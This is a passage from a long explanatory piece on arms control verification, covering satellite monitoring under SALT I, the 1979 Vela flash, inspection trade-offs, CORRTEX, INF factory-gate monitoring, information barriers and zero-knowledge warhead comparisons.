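The text of Article V protects only technical means that a state uses to check compliance. But nobody can tell whether a satellite is photographing a silo to count it or to target it, so in effect the two governments agreed to tolerate each other's spying. They made this deliberate choice to cooperate 12 years after the technology first worked. A State Department history, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, refers to "intensive research" before 1972 into verifying agreements without entering the other side's territory. So officials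 did plan how to use such tools for verification, even though they had not built Corona for it. A funder in 1958 who backed only technology designed for cooperation would not have funded Corona.

### What a photograph could and could not count

SALT I mostly limits things that a satellite can see.

| Item | What satellite photographs show | Limit in the Interim Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | Location, number and new digging | No new ones after 1 July 1972 |
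| Size of silos | The opening, and signs of rebuilding | Growth of no more than 10 to 15 percent |
| Submarines with ballistic missiles | Boats under construction or in port, unless covered | 44 American boats with 710 launch tubes, 62 Soviet boats with 950 |
| Bombers | Aircraft parked on airfields | None |
| Mobile ICBM launchers | Where a launcher was when the satellite passed | None |
| Warheads inside a missile | Nothing | None |
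| Missiles made and stored indoors | The factory or depot, but not what it holds | None |

Silos are easy to count because they take a long time to dig and never move. Warheads are harder to count because, once the silo is closed, a missile with three warheads looks the same from above as a missile with one. Under a freeze on 1,000 launchers, a country could therefore go from 1,000 warheads to 3,000 without breaking the rule. Article IV allowed both sides to modernize their missiles, and in the 1970s both put several warheads on single missiles.

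The United States had proposed banning mobile launchers, but it withdrew the proposal on 20 May 1972 to finish the agreement. It announced instead that it would regard their deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The announcement did not bind the Soviet Union.

The Interim Agreement left out bombers, even though they are easy to photograph and American negotiators were confident that analysts could keep track of them. Good photographs made it possible to limit a weapon, but governments also had to want the limit.

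The limit on silo size depended heavily on definitions. It allowed silo dimensions to grow by 10 to 15 percent, which is 40 to 60 centimeters for a silo four meters wide, so analysts needed sharp pictures. The limit was also looser than it sounds, because a 15 percent increase in both width and depth multiplies a silo's volume by 1.15³, or about 1.52, which leaves room for a missile about 50 percent larger. The agreement banned converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation would not agree to a definition of "heavy." The United States announced its own definition, which did not bind the Soviet Union, so an analyst could measure a silo accurately and still have no shared standard for judging it.

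SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, continued to count launchers. The treaty text, published by the Federation of American Scientists, classifies land-based missiles as intercontinental if their range exceeds 5,500 kilometers. Photographs do not show a missile's range, but a rival can estimate it by tracking test flights with radar. This is one reason national technical means include more than cameras.

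Even new silos could be ambiguous. After the freeze took effect, the United States noticed the Soviet Union building more of them. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists them first among alleged Soviet violations of the Interim Agreement. Moscow said they were launch control posts, and Washington eventually accepted this. The two governments could discuss such cases privately in the Standing Consultative Commission, which they had set up under the ABM Treaty.

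### The cost of secrecy

Outside that commission, officials could not show their evidence. Even the agency that ran the US satellites was secret. For three decades most members of Congress did not know it existed, and the government treated saying its name outside secure rooms as a crime, according to the National Reconnaissance Office (2024).

Because the photographs were secret, senators who voted on SALT I had to rely on officials' assurances that they were good enough, and voters knew even less. The phrase "national technical means" let diplomats protect satellites in a treaty without admitting that their countries had any. But when critics accused Moscow of cheating, officials could not publish the photographs that might have answered them. In February 1978, when the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked about alleged violations, the arms control agency sent it a detailed written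 summary. The government released the Corona images in 1995, almost 23 years after the last flight.

### The flash of September 1979

On 22 September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash from somewhere over the South Atlantic or the Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air produces a double flash because, after the first light escapes, the expanding shock front becomes opaque and hides the hot interior until the front clears again. Wright and De Geer explain in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* that the second peak lasts about 100 times as long as the first and contains 99 percent of the energy. Analysts can estimate the yield from the timing. In this case the dip came after 5 milliseconds and the second peak after 53, and three separate estimates of the yield roughly agreed.

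Vela satellites had recorded 41 double flashes before this one, all caused by known nuclear tests (Krzyzaniak 2019, *Double Flash*). President Carter wrote in his diary that night that the new flash was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing".

*New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) reports from declassified papers that in October a panel of scientists sponsored by the CIA judged the signal consistent with a nuclear explosion. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom the CIA had consulted, said he would bet two to one that it was a nuclear test. The White House then appointed eight scientists under Jack Ruina, an engineering professor at MIT. Garwin joined this panel and changed his mind. In 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion.

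The panel's main reason was a mismatch between the satellite's two light sensors, one of which was more sensitive than the other. If both receive light from the same distant source, a given reading on one should always go with the same reading on the other. The readings fit this pattern during the first pulse, as they had in earlier tests, but not during the second, which suggested that the light came from something close to the satellite. The panel proposed that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

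Wright and De Geer answer that the sensors' readings also drifted apart during a confirmed French test in 1974, though later in the flash. The panel compared the 1979 signal with records of 12 earlier explosions, but it had cut off those records at the point where such drift begins. Wright and De Geer also argue that debris from an impact would mostly have flown away from the sensors. To explain why the drift began early in 1979, they have to assume that the aging satellite was behaving abnormally, citing later tests of its systems that showed something similar.

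Other evidence of a nuclear test was thin. Aircraft found no fallout, although the Air Force took several days to send them, and a report of fallout in New Zealand rain proved false. Other satellites detected nothing, possibly because of cloud or because the flash was outside their view. The strongest support came from the Naval Research Laboratory, which traced underwater sound to the area of South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. A senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency called the Ruina report a "whitewash". The laboratory's 300-page study was still secret when Cohen and Burr's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* described a 2019 meeting of surviving officials and scientists.

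The CIA had once put the likelihood of a test above 90 percent. At that meeting, Richard Muller, who had served on the Ruina panel, put it "as close to zero as it gets", and a former analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory stood by "not proven". Since then, according to Space.com's *The Vela Incident*, a 2022 study has reported a disturbance in the ozone layer shortly after the flash that could fit a shock wave. The published evidence favors a test, most likely by Israel with South African help. But the sensor readings did not match, nobody found debris, and the most important report is not public.

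The Carter administration also had strong reasons not to be convinced. Carter had brokered a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel six months earlier, and Israel was a party to the LTBT. Muller considers the idea of political pressure on the panel insulting. John Despres, then the CIA's intelligence officer for nonproliferation, thought that no pressure had been needed, because the standard of proof for taking action was conveniently far higher than the evidence could meet. In the inspection game, a state that expected such a response would have put its loss from getting caught, L, close to zero, and a better satellite would not have raised it.

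### Commercial satellites

Private companies now sell satellite pictures that anyone can publish, so secrecy is much less of an obstacle than it was. In 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California used commercial images to find more than 100 new missile silos in the Chinese desert. Rodgers and Bermudez also used satellite images to examine the American claim about Lop Nur, and readers could look at the pictures for themselves.

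Groups of satellites can now watch the Earth almost continuously (He, 2026). More frequent pictures should help most with things that move, such as the mobile launchers that SALT I left out. The difficulty has shifted to analyzing so many images. Analysts increasingly use software for this, and *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) discusses how an adversary might attack that software.

But a private company is subject to its own government. In November 2026, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reported that Washington had asked companies to limit distribution of pictures because Iran might use them to target American troops. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) relays New York Times reporting on the same pressure but gives a less flattering motive. Both motives may be real,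 since a picture of a damaged base is useful to an enemy and embarrassing to the base's owner. The 1972 rule would not help here, because it forbids a state to interfere with a rival's satellites but does not require it to let its own companies publish.

That rule has also weakened between the superpowers. The Interim Agreement expired in 1977, and the United States announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2001. New START repeated the promise not to interfere, but it has also expired. The TTBT remains in force, but its similar clause covers only the monitoring of underground tests.

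The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) cites German media reports that Western intelligence services agree Russia may put a nuclear-armed satellite into orbit before the end of 2026. Deploying one would break the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Detonating it could disable many countries' satellites at once, including commercial ones.

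## How can inspectors check compliance without learning military secrets?

Satellites cannot see inside a factory or a missile, so some limits on weapons need inspectors, who may also notice things the treaty does not cover. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack or outbuild. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. From the 1980s on, governments eased the problem with instruments and procedures that collected little beyond what a treaty required. Scientists have since designed ways to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design, but no treaty uses them yet.

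### When no level of access works

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that might secretly build a weapon decides whether to open itself to monitoring. If it stays closed, a rival that monitors it has to rely on its own satellites and spies. If it opens, the rival is more likely to catch it cheating, but may also learn things it could use in a war or an arms race.

An agreement first has to meet a transparency requirement. If we ignore the discount on future payoffs, the monitored state has reason to comply when

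[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λD − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a program that has not succeeded yet. S is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance. D is what the new weapon would be worth to the cheater, compared with getting caught, and k is the cost of the program. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, because the rival also finds out once the weapon works.

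Suppose S is 2, D is 8 and k is 0.1. Then τ must be at least 0.28 if the program has a 10 percent chance of success per period, and at least 0.69 if the chance is 20 percent. A rival therefore has to watch a state more closely when that state could build a weapon faster.

Security also requires that the rival still prefer the agreement to exploiting what it has learned. The two requirements can conflict, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose τ must be at least 0.28 and the agreement is worth 1 to the inspecting state.

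| Access | Chance of detection | Inspecting state's military gain, few secrets nearby | Inspecting state's military gain, many secrets nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own satellites only | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Instruments at a factory gate | 0.35 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Visits to declared bases | 0.60 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Visits anywhere, at any time | 0.95 | 1.5 | 5 |

When few secrets are nearby, either gate instruments or visits to declared bases would support an agreement. When many secrets are nearby, satellites detect too little and every kind of inspection reveals too much. But if engineers could redesign the gate instruments to reduce the military gain from 1.2 to 0.2, an agreement would be possible.

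Coe and Vaynman also find that if access revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the rival would see any new weapons program at once and respond exactly as it would have without an agreement, so it would be no worse off than if it had never signed. As long as both sides complied, they would save the cost of arming. This result assumes that access can make detection nearly certain, which is plausible for battleships but much less so for objects the size of a warhead.

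The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets is worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors have to look in more places. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study the last problem in *Dual Use Deception*. The trade-off is also worse when other secrets are kept in the same places. For example, inspectors can check a ban on producing plutonium at a few large plants. To check a ban on turning plutonium into bombs, they would have to visit many military bases, where explosives testing for a bomb looks much like ordinary weapons work.

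Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had ended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programs and also protected Saddam himself. The CIA had placed people in inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Inspections can also reveal weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown France how poorly prepared it was. Naval treaties worked without inspections because spies could easily see a battleship under construction.

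The theory is hard to prove wrong after the fact, since one can call the trade-off mild if two states reached an agreement and severe if they did not. Coe and Vaynman partly address this problem by showing what officials said at the time. In 1951, for instance, the CIA warned that freer inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also expose more American secrets.

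### Twenty inspections or three

The test ban talks of the early 1960s are a good example. Seismologists could not identify every event, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to some of the places where unexplained ones had occurred. In February 1960 it proposed visiting about 30 percent of them, which it thought would deter cheating. It expected this to mean about 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union, and it offered to accept the same number in the United States and Britain together. Richards and Zavales describe how the two sides then moved:

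| Date | American position on yearly visits | Soviet position on yearly visits |
|---|---|---|
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than before, without a figure | None |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |

The Soviet government argued that inspections would help Western spies, and it had some reason for concern. In 1960 a Pentagon study of how to install 21 monitoring posts in the Soviet Union included plans for large American-built airfields and hired icebreakers to bring in supplies. The U.S. government later dropped the study's cost estimate of $1 billion to $5 billion as inflated. In 1962 American negotiators tried to make inspections less intrusive by offering to hold most of them in a part of Siberia that normally had few earthquakes.

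After the Cuban Missile Crisis, negotiators also discussed sealed automatic seismic stations, called "black boxes", which American and Soviet scientists had jointly proposed. These would have recorded ground motion without inspectors travelling around the country. The United States thought seven might be enough, but the Soviet Union would accept only three. The talks ended in January 1963 without agreement on the stations or on-site inspections, and that summer the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

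Fear of espionage explains why Moscow wanted few visits, but it does not fully explain why the two sides could not agree on a number between three and eight. By 1962, American officials expected 10 to 15 unidentified events a year. Inspecting 30 percent of them would have taken only three to five visits, close to the Soviet offer. But that estimate covered only events above magnitude 4.75, a limit the United States had by then dropped, so there would have been more events to check. A visit also might not find the test. Even so, a sixth visit would probably have exposed few secrets that the third had not.

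### Better monitoring is also better spying

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that better sensors often will not settle such disputes, because a state can use the same information to check an agreement and to plan an attack. *The technology of verification*, published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, similarly describes the instruments for verifying arms control as "exactly the same" as those for gathering intelligence.

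Vaynman asks three questions about a new technology: whether it helps a state monitor its rival without the rival's cooperation, whether it makes weapons easier or harder to hide, and whether the inspected state can control what the technology collects and demonstrate that control to others. A sharper satellite camera does well on the first question but badly on the third, because the state it photographs cannot control where it points. A sealed seismometer at an agreed place does much better on the third, because both sides can examine it and know what it records.

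### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations near each country's main test site. According to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, American university researchers set up the first, in Kazakhstan, on 9 July. The Communist Party's leadership endorsed the project the same day in a *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986). It also told the party's propaganda department to promote the project and asked for an interview in Pravda, so Moscow wanted publicity as well as science.

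NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the project aimed to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The group put the first year's cost at $2.4 million. It began with instruments at the surface and planned to put more sensitive ones in boreholes 300 feet deep, where it expected them to detect explosions of a few tons at the test site. In September 1987, scientists from both countries set off three large chemical explosions in the area to test the stations.

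The seismic stations posed little risk to Soviet secrets because they stood around the test site, not on it, and recorded only ground motion. The Soviet government had offered three sealed instrument boxes in 1963. Now it let foreigners bring their own equipment, although it was also publicly campaigning for a test ban and had more to gain from seeming open.

The Reagan administration was less enthusiastic and would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed American sites only if they also watched a nuclear test in Nevada and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the American government's preferred way of measuring yield. The NRDC saw this as an attempt to force the government's agenda on the visitors. The Soviet side said these seismologists were the wrong people for such a demonstration, and the seismologists did not visit the sites on that trip.

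### Measuring each other's tests

Governments soon began cooperating officially on CORRTEX, a method of estimating a nuclear explosion's yield. Engineers place an electrical cable in a hole close to the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the near end while a recorder sends electrical pulses along what is left. The pulses return sooner as the cable gets shorter, so engineers can calculate the shock wave's speed and use it to estimate the yield. The method avoids the seismologists' dispute over how Soviet rock carries seismic waves, but it puts foreign engineers and their cable within meters of a nuclear device.

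The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had gone unratified since 1974. At a summit in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment to help them settle how to verify it, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988). Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each side could use its own methods.

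The White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and nonintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use. The United States was promoting its own method, but in 1990 the two sides signed a verification protocol that provided for measurements of this kind, with devices to keep the cables from picking up signals about the bomb itself. The treaty entered into force that year.

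The experiment also gave scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories their first chance to work together, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought personal contact with American nuclear physicists was the experiment's main result, ahead of any monitoring procedure.

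### At the factory gate

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, a missile that satellites could lose track of because it traveled on a mobile launcher. A harder problem was that the Soviet Union made the SS-20 in the same factory, at Votkinsk, as the SS-25, a long-range missile the treaty allowed. The two looked alike from outside and had the same first stage.

In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials gradually realized that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own stealth aircraft and radar factories either. The CIA recommended doing without inspections. During the second round of talks, the United States proposed permanent monitoring at the gate of one missile factory.

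Inspectors at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk only had to establish that no SS-20s were leaving, so they did not need to see how the Soviet Union built its missiles. Light beams across the exit measured the outline of each vehicle. Vehicles too small to hold a banned missile could pass without further checks. Inspectors examined the rest more closely, and railcars with missiles went through CargoScan, a large American X-ray machine that imaged a limited part of the missile, enough to distinguish the second stage of an SS-25 from that of an SS-20. Soviet inspectors had a similar post at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah.

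The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was the first US treaty to allow American and Soviet inspectors on each other's soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). It also let them measure radiation from the missiles' warheads, which *Radiation detection in treaty verification* describes as the treaty's only check on nuclear components. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so their neutron readings differed. Inspectors used this difference to tell which missile was in a closed canister. They did not have to confirm what was in the warheads, which the treaty let both countries keep.

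The parties still argued about what the X-ray machine, CargoScan, could reveal. Lifflander (2015) recalls that it was the only part of the verification system that fell behind schedule, and that in March 1990 a missile left Votkinsk while the two sides disagreed about whether the machine was ready. By the end of the month they had agreed on changes that met Soviet concerns, and American inspectors were scanning railcars.

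Equipment was only part of what eased the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet political leaders also came to think the military opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, whose exposure might embarrass generals but would not help the United States win a war. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), places more weight on domestic politics. According to a summary from the New Books Network, it argues that changes of leadership and other political uncertainty can make arms control possible. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise fits both explanations, so the INF Treaty alone cannot show how much the X-ray machine mattered.

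### Counting warheads under covers

START I, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range missiles, where both sides had more to lose. Baker points out that the two governments had first tried inspections on the less important intermediate-range weapons.

To count warheads, START inspectors chose a missile and their hosts opened its front end. The hosts could cover the warheads, so the inspectors saw how many there were but not their exact shape. This required no advanced technology, and American engineers who looked for instruments to improve on it found none that readily solved its problems. Inspectors could also use neutron detectors to check a host's claim that an object was not nuclear. Showing that an object gives off no unusual radiation is much easier than showing that it is a real warhead, and the test reveals almost nothing.

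Sandia, the American laboratory that designed much of the INF equipment, recommends in slides about it that monitoring equipment be kept simple. Both parties have to be sure that a device does its agreed job "and nothing else". The host worries that it may secretly record or transmit, and the inspectors worry that the host may have rigged it, but a cloth cover gives neither side much to worry about.

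### Information barriers

Future treaties might limit warheads in storage, which inspectors can't count by counting missiles or launchers. Inspectors would then need to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead rather than scrap metal, or that the object a country is dismantling is really a weapon. Plutonium and uranium give off radiation at characteristic energies, so a good detector can identify them through the container, but it can also reveal military secrets.

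Time's *When In Doubt, Check It Out* reported that Gorbachev said in December 1987 that the Soviet Union could detect warheads on ships, and even determine their capacity, without going aboard. In July 1989 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy tested radiation detectors on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. An American detector placed against a missile launcher picked up both uranium and weapons-grade plutonium in the warhead. With a long enough measurement, specialists could also infer how the warhead was built, which no nuclear power wants inspectors to know.

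An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object and shows inspectors only a pass or fail. A computer inside a sealed, shielded box analyzes the object's radiation, lights a green or red lamp, and erases the data. It can check for agreed attributes, such as whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than a set amount. That amount can be well below what a warhead contains, so a green light does not reveal how much plutonium is inside. But a plain lump of plutonium might also pass. A stricter method compares the object's radiation with a template recorded from a known warhead, but then somebody has to protect the template, which is very sensitive.

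From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on using such devices to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated such a system to Russian visitors, using a real plutonium component from a weapon. Britain and Norway later developed a barrier together. In a 2009 exercise, Norwegians played a nuclear power dismantling a weapon, with radioactive cobalt standing in for the plutonium, and British specialists played inspectors. The exercise was useful because Norway has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, so British scientists could not show their partners a design.

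These trials established that a device can measure a secret object and display only a simple answer, but not that a suspicious government would believe the answer. A device built by the host might give a passing result for any object, while the host may fear that one built by the inspectors has hidden memory. One remedy is to make many identical copies and let the other side choose at random which to use and which to take apart. But if either side took home a copy that had been near a real warhead, it would raise new fears about what was still in its memory. Baker recommends developing similar privacy-preserving checks for AI chips.

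### Learning only that two objects match

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that would never record the secret. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspectors would fire neutrons through a warhead known to be real and through another object, and learn only whether the two match.

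Suppose three detectors stand behind an object presented as a warhead. A real warhead lets 300 neutrons through to the first, 500 to the second and 200 to the third. These numbers are secret because they reveal where the warhead is dense. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with enough counts that a real warhead would bring its total to 1,000. The inspectors see only the totals. If someone has replaced the core of the warhead with a lighter material, 650 neutrons reach the second detector, and its total is 1,150 instead of 1,000.

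| Detector | Real warhead (secret) | Host's preload (secret) | Total for a real warhead | Total for the fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| 3 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Counts vary by chance, typically by about √1,000, or 32, for a count that averages 1,000, so an excess of 150 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. This variation might leak information if the host added exactly 700 counts to the first detector, because its total would then vary by only about √300, or 17. The host therefore uses neutrons for the preload too, so that the preload also varies and every detector's total varies by about 32, whatever the warhead looks like.

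The host could still cheat by preparing the preload to suit the fake, adding only 350 counts to the second detector so that the fake also gives 1,000. To prevent this, the inspectors have the host prepare two sets of detectors, then choose at random which set goes behind the known warhead and which goes behind the object under test. If the host prepared one set for each object, it has a 50 percent chance of being caught. If it prepared both sets for the fake, the known warhead will give the wrong totals. Each repetition with fresh detectors halves the host's chance of escaping detection, so after five rounds the chance is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. In the simplest inspection game, a much higher chance of escape would still be low enough to deter cheating.

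The method has two weaknesses. Inspectors learn that two objects match, but they still need a reason to believe that one of them is a real warhead. They might choose it at random from missiles on duty, on the assumption that no country would fill its own arsenal with fakes. An honest host may also reveal part of the warhead's design, because a warhead that sits slightly out of place will produce totals other than 1,000, and the pattern of errors may contain information about it.

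In 2016 a Princeton group that included Glaser and Goldston tested the method on arrangements of steel and aluminum cubes and detected changes in the pattern. In 2018 physicists at MIT demonstrated a related method, which uses a beam of photons to compare isotopes, on stand-ins for warheads made partly from uranium. Neither group used a real warhead. Both methods worked in the laboratory, but nobody has yet shown that they work in an inspection, where the two governments may dispute the equipment.

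### Why no treaty uses them

No treaty has needed to authenticate warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which are large and easier to count than warheads. For warheads on missiles, inspectors could count covered objects and accept each one as a warhead. The host had no reason to put fakes on its missiles, because they would count against its limit. A state has reason to use fakes only when a treaty rewards it for destroying warheads. In 1997 the American and Russian presidents agreed that a START III treaty should cover the destruction of warheads, but their governments never concluded one.

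Practical problems also remain unsolved. The agencies that guard weapon designs would have to approve each device, and inspectors would have to track each warhead continuously from its missile to the dismantling plant. Political conditions have worsened too. According to Rakotoarimanga's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (2026), the end of New START removed the last binding transparency arrangement for American and Russian long-range forces. *Inspections Without Inspectors*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, would keep the treaty's limits but replace visits with satellites, with each side exposing its weapons to the other's cameras at agreed times. That might be easier to negotiate, but satellites cannot confirm that a warhead is genuine.

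### Which tools came before an agreement

| Tool | When it was developed | Agreement that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandia's unattended seismic station | Late 1970s, during test ban talks | None at the time |
| NRDC stations near Semipalatinsk | From 1986 | None |
| CORRTEX measurements at a rival's test site | 1980s, after the two sides signed the TTBT but before they ratified it | TTBT, in force from 1990 |
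| Monitoring of a missile factory's gate | Research from 1983; X-ray machine ready in 1990 | INF Treaty, 1987 |
| Procedures for counting covered warheads | During the START talks, building on INF experience | START I, 1991 |
| Information barriers | Mostly from the 1990s | None |
| Zero-knowledge comparison | From 2014 | None |

The gate equipment is the best example of useful early preparation. In 1983 the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency commissioned a study of inspections, which became Baker, Hart and Doherty's *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*. Late that year, just after the first round of INF talks broke down, the Pentagon also asked Sandia how to monitor factory gates. Sandia had a full-scale demonstration site before the treaty was signed, though CargoScan itself was late. *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*,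 a case study from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, concludes that engineers had developed the treaty's verification methods before negotiators raised the subject, and that the work had an important effect only "after a period of latency", once politics had changed.

Developing verification technology did not always lead to an agreement. Sandia's *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* says that the laboratory fielded its unattended seismic station in less than 18 months while negotiators were discussing further limits on underground tests. Those talks stopped without a treaty. Information barriers were developed more than 20 years ago, and no treaty uses them yet.

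## Did better verification technology lead to agreements?

Better verification technology influenced what arms agreements covered more than when governments signed them. Satellites could count missile silos for about a decade before SALT I limited those silos. Seismologists could monitor most underground tests by the late 1960s, but governments kept testing for more than two decades afterward. In 1972 the superpowers banned biological weapons without any means of checking compliance.

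### How to tell the explanations apart

One common account is that verification technology made agreements possible by letting each state check whether its rival was complying. Another, more cautious account is that the technology was necessary but politics decided the timing. Critics of American policy add that demands for better verification often gave opponents of a treaty a respectable reason for delay.

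These accounts make different predictions. Before signing a treaty, a government insists on some minimum chance of catching a violation. Engineers can improve the chance of detection, but the minimum is a political choice. If officials set the minimum in good faith and verification is the only obstacle, a treaty should follow soon after the technology meets it. If politics decides the timing, the technology may exceed the minimum for years before anybody signs. If the demand is a pretext, officials will raise the minimum whenever the chance of detection rises.

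The most useful evidence is what officials did once instruments met a verification standard that those officials had stated in advance. It also helps to compare how much verification the same government demanded for treaties it wanted and for treaties it did not. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons, is a useful comparison because it has no verification system.

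| Agreement | Signed | Rule | Means of checking | Did the means exist beforehand? | What else decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTBT | 1963 | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Each state's own sensors | Yes for air and sea, barely for space | Fallout, the Cuban Missile Crisis, freedom to test underground |
| SALT I | 1972 | Freeze on missile launchers, limits on missile defenses | National technical means | Yes, since 1960 | Similar missile numbers, cost of missile defenses |
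| BWC | 1972 | No biological weapons | None | No | The US had already given them up |
| TTBT | 1974, in force 1990 | Underground tests of at most 150 kilotons | Seismology, later also measurements at test sites | Yes, but Washington misjudged Soviet yields | Both sides wanted to keep testing |
| INF | 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, inspections, factory monitoring | Mostly | American missiles in Europe, Gorbachev |
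| START I | 1991, in force 1994 | 6,000 long-range warheads each | Satellites, inspections, missile test data | Mostly, from the INF Treaty | Easing of the Cold War |
| CTBT | 1996, not in force | No nuclear explosions | International sensor network, plus inspections once in force | Seismology yes, the full network no | End of the Cold War, a bargain over nonproliferation |

### The idea of 1959 and the treaty of 1963

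In early 1959 American officials concluded that underground tests would be harder to monitor than the Geneva experts had thought. Richards and Zavales recount that on 13 April Eisenhower proposed banning only "policeable tests", meaning those in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometers. Khrushchev vehemently refused, objecting that the Americans would go on testing underground and in space, and that all tests were policeable anyway. In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered a similar partial ban, and the Soviet Union rejected it because it allowed underground tests.

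On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a partial ban, and for the first time he did not also demand a pause in underground testing. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. The Americans tried one last time for a comprehensive ban but gave up after a few days. The two sides had agreed on a text by 25 July.

Monitoring cannot explain why Khrushchev refused in 1959 and agreed in 1963, because experts had already found few problems detecting tests in the air and at sea in 1958. By 1963, the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought both governments close to nuclear war. The huge test series of 1961 and 1962 had raised radioactivity worldwide, and some scientists thought measures to protect milk might be needed. The United States was also moving towards a strategy of targeting Soviet weapons, which made very large warheads less desirable and reduced the need to test in the atmosphere.

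Leaders who wanted a test ban were willing to accept a gap in monitoring. In 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, judged detection adequate for the atmosphere and the oceans but thought that tests in space would be hard to detect. The 1963 treaty banned them anyway, before the United States had launched its first Vela satellite to detect them, and its text doesn't mention verification.

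Doubts about seismology did more to prevent a comprehensive ban in 1963. The American, Soviet and British leaders all apparently wanted one, and Washington and Moscow differed by only a handful of inspections a year. If American officials had known how few Soviet earthquakes would look like explosions, they might have accepted the number of inspections Khrushchev offered. But Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a comprehensive ban even then. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the partial ban only on four conditions, including an extensive program of underground tests. The Senate approved the partial ban by 80 votes to 19.

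For the LTBT, then, the record favors the view that technology limited the scope and politics decided the date.

### Satellites and inspectors

SALT I is the best example of technology making an agreement possible. According to Baker, Soviet negotiators rejected inspections because they feared espionage. Without inspections or satellites, neither side could have relied on a count of the other's silos. But satellites were not enough on their own. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, so it had little reason to freeze its numbers. By 1972 it had caught up, and both governments wanted to avoid an expensive race to build missile defenses.

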